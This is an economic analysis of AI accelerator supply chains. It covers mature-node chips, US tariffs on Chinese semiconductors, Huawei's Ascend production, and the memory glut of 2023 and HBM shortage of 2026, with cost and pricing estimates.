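Spare capacity for making older-generation chips cannot directly relieve the shortage of accelerators, because the transistors it produces are too large. Epoch AI puts the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin at 224 million transistors per square millimeter. A 28-nanometer process fits roughly 30 million in the same area. At full density, an 800-square-millimeter Rubin-class die would hold 179 billion transistors. The same number would cover about 6,000 square millimeters at 28 nanometers, or seven dies of the largest size chipmakers can print. Those seven dies would need far more packaging and electricity to do the same work.

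Upgrading a mature line requires different equipment. China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC uses older machines to expose the same layer several times. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a machine finishes a quarter as many layers a day, and each extra step can introduce errors.

Those errors matter more on large chips. If defects are spread evenly at D per square centimeter, the share of dies with area A that have no defects is

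Y = e^(−D·A).

In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Huawei cut the size of each logic die from about 665 square millimeters in its Ascend 910C accelerator to about 400 in the newer Ascend 950, probably for this reason. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%.

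Mature fabs can, however, make one part of an accelerator package, the interposer. This wiring layer sits under the dies and memory and does not need tiny transistors. Liang (2026), in *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*, describes interposers and related parts as a large new market for mature fabs. Because advanced packaging is in short supply, making these parts is the most direct way for mature fabs to increase the number of accelerators.

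### What cheaper mature chips would save

Every accelerator also needs dozens of supporting chips. Power-management chips and transistors convert incoming power to the low voltages processors need. Microcontrollers run fans and power supplies, sensors track temperature, and another chip lets operators monitor and restart a server remotely.

The main public cost breakdowns do not list these chips separately, but they allow a rough estimate. A $3.5 million rack with 72 accelerators costs about $48,600 per accelerator. Two parts of that cost contain most of the mature chips:

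- Power delivery, the circuit board, assembly and testing cost about $500 per B200. If half of that pays for mature chips, they cost $250.
- Power supplies, batteries, fans and similar parts make up about 20% of the rack, or $9,700 per accelerator. If a tenth of that pays for mature chips, they cost $970.

The total is about $1,220, or 2.5% of the rack's cost. The two fractions are assumptions, so the table also shows a lower and a higher share. The table is based on the assumption that server makers pass on the whole saving from a 30% price cut and that buyers spend it on more computing power.

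| Mature chips' share of rack cost | Saving per rack | Fall in rack cost | Growth brought forward, at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,500 | 0.3% | 1 day |
| 2.5% | $26,250 | 0.75% | 3 days |
| 5% | $52,500 | 1.5% | 6 days |

Even these small gains are probably overestimates. A foundry's price is only part of what a finished chip costs, and as long as memory limits the number of accelerators, buyers who saved money would mostly bid up the price of the same supply. Prices are also rising, and an 11% increase in the price of mature chips would add about $9,600 to the cost of the rack.

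A shortage of mature chips could do much more damage than a high price, because a rack cannot run without its power chips. A month's wait costs about 3.3% of the accelerators' value, the same as when a transformer arrives late. For 72 accelerators at $35,000 each, that is $83,000, so a ten-day delay would cancel the saving from a 30% cut in the price of mature chips.

Chinese fabs may already be helping to prevent such delays. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC makes 90.8% of its sales in China, so few of its chips go directly to American servers. But TrendForce found that Taiwanese foundries were switching lines from display chips to power chips, and that the display-chip customers were moving to China. Without China's expansion, those customers would be competing with AI companies for the same Taiwanese wafers. China's subsidies have probably made the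 current shortage milder, though they have not made AI compute noticeably cheaper.

### The US tariff on Chinese chips

The United States treats the same expansion as a threat. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) concluded a year-long Section 301 investigation, separate from the later inquiry into excess capacity. It found that China's drive to dominate the chip industry was unreasonable and burdened American commerce, and counted more than 100 Chinese plans for the industry over 25 years. China's last published targets were 80% of domestic sales and 56% of the international market.

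The resulting tariff started at 0% on December 23, 2025, and is due to rise on June 23, 2027. USTR must announce the new rate by May 24, 2027, 30 days before the increase. The new rate will be added to an existing 50% tariff on Chinese chips. If it were 25%, the combined tariff on a $10 chip would rise from $5 to $7.50.

The June 2027 date was unchanged in mid-2026, according to Steptoe's *USTR Initiates Second Four-Year Review of Section 301 China Technology Transfer Tariffs*. JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* argues that leaving the tariff rate undecided gives President Trump something to trade in talks with China.

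USTR mainly argues that dependence on Chinese chips gives China power over its customers. China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials that chipmakers need, and it could do the same with chips. TSMC's retreat from older processes makes this concern more serious, because buyers will have fewer alternatives.

USTR also argues that subsidized Chinese competition takes sales from foreign companies and discourages them from investing. That argument fits the years of price wars better than 2026, when UMC and other Taiwanese foundries are running near full capacity and raising prices. TSMC and Samsung are leaving parts of the market because AI chips are more profitable, and a tariff on Chinese chips would do little to bring them back. The tariff could still encourage smaller foundries to invest if they expect another glut.

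The argument against the tariff is that American buyers would pay more while other suppliers have little capacity to spare. According to TrendForce, a new chip design usually takes nearly a year to reach mass production. The 18 months' notice therefore gives buyers time to switch, but only if another foundry will take their orders.

The tariff would add little to the cost of AI servers. If every older-generation chip in a server rack came from China and buyers paid all of an additional 50% tariff, the rack would cost 1.25% more. The real increase would be lower because the tariff covers chips and chip materials but not finished servers or power supplies. Companies can therefore avoid it by putting the chips into products abroad, as with laptop screens in 1991. This workaround also limits how much the tariff can reduce American dependence on Chinese chips.

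### China's own accelerators

China's AI accelerators could add more to AI computing power than its older-generation chips do. Export controls keep most of the best foreign accelerators out of the country, so a Huawei chip rarely replaces an Nvidia chip that a Chinese company would otherwise have bought. Even when it does, Nvidia can sell that chip elsewhere as long as demand exceeds supply. Accelerators made from Chinese wafers and memory therefore mostly add to the world's supply.

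Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's own output. The estimate divides them by their source of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
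| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The chips with foreign memory less clearly add to supply, since another company could have used that memory. The other 990,000 chips each have about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s. That is about 2% of Nvidia's output and would bring the growth of AI compute forward by nine days at most. Including Google's and Amazon's chips in the world total would lower that figure further.

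The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce HBM, and the stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Production is also limited by capacity on SMIC's most advanced lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that 15 chip companies are competing for those lines, so wafers could become the tighter limit as the memory supply grows.

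These limits affect even one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power capacity from the number and size of the cooling units in satellite images, then uses Huawei's sales to work out which chips it probably contains. The estimate is 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (with a range of 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

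Horinger is also poor evidence of what China can make by itself. An examination of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so much of the site's computing power may depend on foreign parts that Chinese companies stockpiled or obtained despite the controls. A building due to open in early 2028 should use the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the building will bring the site to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

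Looser export controls would give China more computing power much sooner. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that three million H200s would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But while chipmakers are at full capacity, selling those chips to China would leave fewer for other buyers.

Chinese buyers get worse value from this extra supply. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, which would give the B300 about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. The two are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, so the Huawei chip compares better on tasks that mainly involve moving data, such as generating a model's answers word by word. Nvidia's more mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

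## Memory from the glut of 2023 to the shortage of 2026

China's older-generation chips make up too little of a server's cost for a glut to matter much to AI. Memory is a better test of whether overcapacity could make AI compute cheaper, because it is the most expensive component of an accelerator and its makers have repeatedly built too much capacity. Memory makers lost billions of dollars in 2023. By late 2026, they were earning more than four times as much as a year earlier from almost the same amount of memory.

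### Why memory swings between glut and shortage

A new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to open, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, so their decisions determine how much memory buyers can get years later.

Like SMIC, memory makers have a reason to keep their fabs running in a slump, even when prices are below full cost, because they can't recover the cost of the buildings and machines by stopping. Their continued production adds to the glut, which is costing them money.

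Companies can save cash more easily by postponing their next fab. That has little effect on supply at first, but when demand recovers, the fab still takes years to build. High prices then lead all three companies to expand at once, which can cause the next glut.

### The slump and the turn to HBM

Demand for computers and phones fell in 2022, after the pandemic boom, while memory makers were still adding capacity. DRAM revenue dropped 62% in three quarters, from $25.6 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $9.7 billion in the first quarter of 2023, according to TrendForce. Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won in 2023 and SK Hynix lost almost 8 trillion. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year. SK Hynix planned to cut investment by more than half, and Micron cut investment by about 40%.

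The memory glut did not make accelerators cheap. Nvidia's H100 was hard to get throughout 2023 because TSMC could not package enough of the chips. Cheaper memory therefore could not increase output, and Nvidia had no reason to lower the chip's price.

HBM was the most attractive product for memory makers to invest in after the slump. It once sold for four to five times as much as DDR5, the ordinary DRAM used in servers, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. But HBM takes up more of a wafer. Its chips need room for vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of all DRAM wafers (h) and of all the bits they yield (b). The wafer area that HBM needs per bit, relative to ordinary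 DRAM, is then

(h / b) / [(1 − h) / (1 − b)].

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Wafer area per bit, relative to ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 times |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 times |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 times |

When fabs are full, an extra gigabyte of HBM therefore costs the world almost three gigabytes of ordinary memory.

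Trade policy also changed who got the HBM. China was a major buyer until US export controls closed that market at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. American chip designers soon used up the supply that China could no longer buy, so the controls redistributed memory without increasing the total supply.

### Prices and allocation

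Contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. TrendForce then raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026 to an increase of 90–95%, as EMSNow reported. It later forecast smaller increases of 13–18% for the third quarter, in *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and 10–15% for the fourth, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). Together, these increases would make prices 3.4 to 4.0 times as high as in the third quarter of 2025, even without counting the second quarter of 2026, when prices also rose.

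Sales figures show a similar rise. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue grew 369% in a year, to nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier.

Large cloud companies were better protected than other buyers. According to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026), several signed multi-year agreements that limit price increases, so suppliers raise prices mainly on memory that such agreements don't cover. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that phone makers are building fewer phones and that memory for PCs could become scarcer in 2027 as suppliers move more capacity to servers. CSIS reports that data centers will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. In June, American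 carmakers, medical device makers and retailers were among the industries that asked the Trump administration to address the shortage.

HBM prices have risen more slowly because buyers and suppliers set them once a year. Since early 2026, memory makers have earned more from a wafer of DDR5 than from a wafer of HBM, so they can threaten to switch back to ordinary memory unless accelerator designers pay more. Analysts expect HBM prices to rise by more than 50% in 2027, and the bank UBS expects 79%, according to TrendForce News' *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026). TrendForce's own researchers predicted in June that contract prices would multiply.

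### Fewer gigabytes and more expensive servers

The shortage probably reduced the number of accelerators that companies could build in 2026, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of the reduction. TSMC's packaging shortfall was on course to shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by its end, but waiting times for AI chips did not improve because HBM supply had become the limit, according to Cortex Advisory.

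Designers can respond by using less memory per chip. Nvidia is considering versions of its 2027 Rubin Ultra accelerator with eight layers of memory per stack instead of twelve. The same number of memory dies would then supply 50% more accelerators, though each would have less room for large models. Computing power can also grow faster than memory. Nvidia's Rubin chips have about as much HBM as the previous generation but calculate much faster.

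The effect is clearer in prices. Server makers have told large customers that many Nvidia-based systems will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). With a 15% increase, a fixed budget would buy 13% fewer servers, a loss equal to about 1.8 months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. CCIA's estimate for a 25% tariff on chips and servers is almost the same size.

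A 15% increase on a $3.5 million rack with 72 accelerators is about $7,300 per accelerator. A 79% rise in the price of the 288 gigabytes of HBM in a B300, from Epoch AI's $14–17 per gigabyte, would add about $3,500 of that. The rest would have to come from other memory in the rack, storage or higher profits.

Nvidia's results suggest that it can pass on more than the full cost. It reported that its gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, even though memory prices rose. To keep a 75% margin, a company must raise its price by $4 for every extra dollar of cost. The investment firm Fubon estimates that Nvidia could keep a margin of 75–80% by raising system prices even if its HBM costs nearly doubled.

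One forecast implies that memory will absorb all the growth in data center budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) expects the largest cloud companies to increase capital spending by 50% in 2027, with memory and storage chips rising from 47% of the total to 68%. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $53 goes to everything else. In 2027, they would spend $150, with $48 going to everything else, a fall of 9%. Such a fall is hard to reconcile with TSMC's plans to make many more processors, so the 68% is probably too high.

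### What subsidies added

The new memory plants that the United States and Japan are subsidizing will open too late to ease the 2026 shortage. The table lists the companies' plans, some of which date from late 2025.

| Project | Public support | Planned start | Memory for accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho | Share of a $6.2 billion grant; tax credit | First fab in mid-2027, second by the end of 2028 | Yes, DRAM that can go into HBM |
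| Micron, New York | Share of the same grant; tax credit | About 2030 | Possibly, depending on the product mix |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | Grant of up to $458 million; tax credit | 2028 | Yes, but it stacks and packages memory made elsewhere |
| Micron, Hiroshima | Up to ¥500 billion | About 2028 | Yes, HBM |
| SK Hynix, Yongin | South Korean tax credit | Added supply from 2028 | Yes, DRAM that can go into HBM |
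| CXMT, China | State investment | Already producing and expanding | Mostly ordinary DRAM |

Some of the capacity in Micron's American fabs might not have been built without subsidies. The company kept its Idaho project going in 2023 while it cut investment elsewhere, and the promise of CHIPS Act money gave it a reason to continue. The grant became final only in December 2024, when the market was already recovering. Micron wants to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, which it could do by building less in Asia, but it is also expanding in Japan, Singapore and Taiwan.

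Japan is offering to pay up to a third of the ¥1.5 trillion cost of Micron's HBM plant in Hiroshima (Cuofano, 2025, *The AI Memory Chokepoint*). The subsidy could decide whether the plant is worth building in a slump, but at late-2026 prices Micron would have good reason to build it without help. The world's DRAM makers took in enough revenue in one quarter to pay for ten $20 billion fabs.

The same is true of South Korea, which raised its tax credit for large chipmakers' investments from 15% to 20% in 2025. The credit gives SK Hynix and Samsung more money to build with, but they already have plenty, and construction takes time however much they spend. SK Hynix may have only a sixth of its planned new capacity running by 2028, according to *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* (Saleem, 2026). The two companies' newest sites, in the southwest of the country,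 would take a decade to complete.

Saleem argues that the slow expansion helps a lawsuit accusing DRAM makers of fixing prices. Slow construction is weak evidence of collusion, because companies that went through the 2023 glut have their own reasons to expand cautiously. But three cautious companies can keep prices high without an agreement, and the 1986 memory pact showed how profitable lower output can be.

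China's CXMT is the clearest example of a government paying a memory maker to expand through a slump. It lost money every year from 2022 to 2024 but kept adding capacity. Export controls limit the chipmaking machines it can buy, and most of its chips are ordinary DRAM. Its early HBM is for Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's.

CXMT could still help accelerator makers elsewhere by supplying ordinary memory, if that led the three leading companies to make more HBM. If CXMT added ordinary DRAM equal to 5% of the world's bits, and the leaders cut their own ordinary output by the same amount, they would free 4.3% of the world's DRAM wafers, based on TrendForce's 2026 figures. Those wafers would be enough to increase HBM output by almost a fifth. However, the leaders would need more equipment for stacking and testing, and they will not switch while DDR5 is more profitable. Some American buyers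 might also refuse Chinese memory for political reasons.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasts put the end of the shortage in late 2027 or later. In November, TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise or hold steady in every quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Its quarterly ranges compound to an increase of 8–31% over the year. Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around the middle of 2027.

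TrendForce reasons that new AI products will use wafers as fast as companies can add them. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that the supply gap will widen in 2027 even as all three leading makers open new fabs. TrendForce expects supply of standard server memory modules to grow by only 15–20%, much more slowly than shipments of the processors that need them.

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports a more alarming forecast from unnamed industry sources, who expect supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Output is unlikely to fall that far while fabs are full and new ones are opening, so the figure makes more sense as a cut in shipments to low-priority customers.

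The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell is more optimistic about supply. It expects the supply gap to narrow significantly in 2027 as capacity grows, and sales to keep growing through 2028 before a possible fall in 2029, according to Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors' fears of an earlier reversal had halted a rally in memory stocks. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, warns that the risk of a glut may come when the new factories start production, as in earlier cycles. China's expansion could add to the surplus, since most of its planned DRAM capacity should be available within two years, according to EconoTimes.

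Stockpiling makes the market's turn hard to predict. TrendForce found that American cloud companies' DRAM inventories grew in spring 2026 because a shortage of server processors had slowed assembly. It also found that buyers had reason to store more before 2027. Suppose a company uses 100 units of memory a quarter and orders 120 to build up a reserve. If it later runs the reserve down by 20 a quarter, its orders fall by a third, to 80, even though it still uses 100.

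The shortage will therefore likely last through most of 2027. A surplus in 2028 is possible but far from certain, and depends on whether the new fabs open on schedule and how much AI demand grows before they open.

### How much cheaper memory would save

If the price of HBM fell by half, the memory in a B200 would cost $1,450 less. Losses from failed packages would also fall, bringing the total saving to about $1,800, or 28% of the $6,400 that Epoch AI estimates a B200 costs to produce. Nvidia's pricing would determine how much of that saving reaches buyers.

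| Nvidia's response | Cut in a $35,000 price | Equivalent progress in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole saving | None | None |
| Passes on half | $900 (2.6%) | 24 days |
| Passes on the full saving | $1,800 (5.1%) | 48 days |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | About $9,800 (28%) | 10 months |

As with a per-chip subsidy, Nvidia would probably keep most of the saving until supply caught up with demand, though it would pass on more if customers could switch to a rival. Google and Amazon would benefit more directly because they pay for much of the memory in their own accelerators.

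The dollar savings would be larger for newer chips. TrendForce expects the next generation of memory, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. At that price, the memory for an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would cost $6,900 to $12,700, more than the whole production cost of a B200. Halving the price would save $3,500 to $6,300 per accelerator, but would only return the price per gigabyte to roughly what Epoch AI assumed for the B200.

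A fall in all memory prices would matter more than a fall in HBM prices alone. If memory and storage really take 47% of cloud companies' capital spending, halving their price would let the same budget buy 31% more equipment. That would put AI compute about 3.5 months ahead of its current growth path, if sellers passed on the savings and TSMC could make the extra processors.

### Too much building or too little demand

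A memory glut can start with overbuilding or with a slump in AI demand, and the two have very different consequences for AI. If chipmakers open fabs faster than AI demand grows, memory gets cheaper, designers can put more of it in each accelerator, and data centers keep buying. If AI companies cut their orders, existing accelerators become cheap to rent, but few companies buy new ones, and chipmakers cancel fabs.

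The difference depends on what a data center has already paid for. Let P be the cost of installing an accelerator, H the hours it will run and c its running cost per hour. Its owner keeps it running as long as the rent is above c, but a new one is worth buying only if the rent is above

c + P / H.

Suppose P is $48,600, the cost per accelerator of the rack above, and the accelerator runs 80% of the time for four years, or about 28,000 hours. If power, space and staff cost $0.50 an hour, a new accelerator must rent for at least $2.23 an hour to cover its costs, before interest and profit. At $1 an hour, owners would keep existing accelerators running, but nobody would buy more. A memory glut caused by overbuilding lowers P, so new purchases make sense at a lower rent, whereas in a demand slump the rent collapses.

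Rental prices in late 2026 are far above this level. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied hourly prices of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 on November 28. At $9.52, a B200 in constant use would earn back $48,600 in about seven months, not counting running costs. The B200's rental price could fall by three quarters and still be above $2.23.

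Older chips are also expensive to rent for their age. In mid-October, renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are less reliable because customers may negotiate discounts or rent elsewhere.

H100 rents had fallen to around $2 an hour in some markets by late 2024. If they had kept falling in line with the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, an H100 would have cost about $0.90 an hour two years later, a third of the October transaction price. Nvidia's sales kept growing during the earlier fall, so it did not reflect a slump in demand. When rents fall, continued growth in orders for new accelerators therefore indicates that supply is catching up, while a drop in orders indicates that demand is weakening.

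A demand slump would slow the growth of AI compute even as it made existing chips cheap. If installed computing power normally grows 2.6-fold in a year and companies buy only half as many new accelerators as planned, the total would grow 1.8-fold and end the year 31% lower than planned. That is a delay of almost five months at 2.5-fold annual growth. Memory makers would quickly lose sales. Data centers use about 70% of their output, so a 30% cut in data center purchases would reduce total demand by 21%. If the three companies then cut investment as they did in 2023, memory could be scarce again when AI demand recovered.
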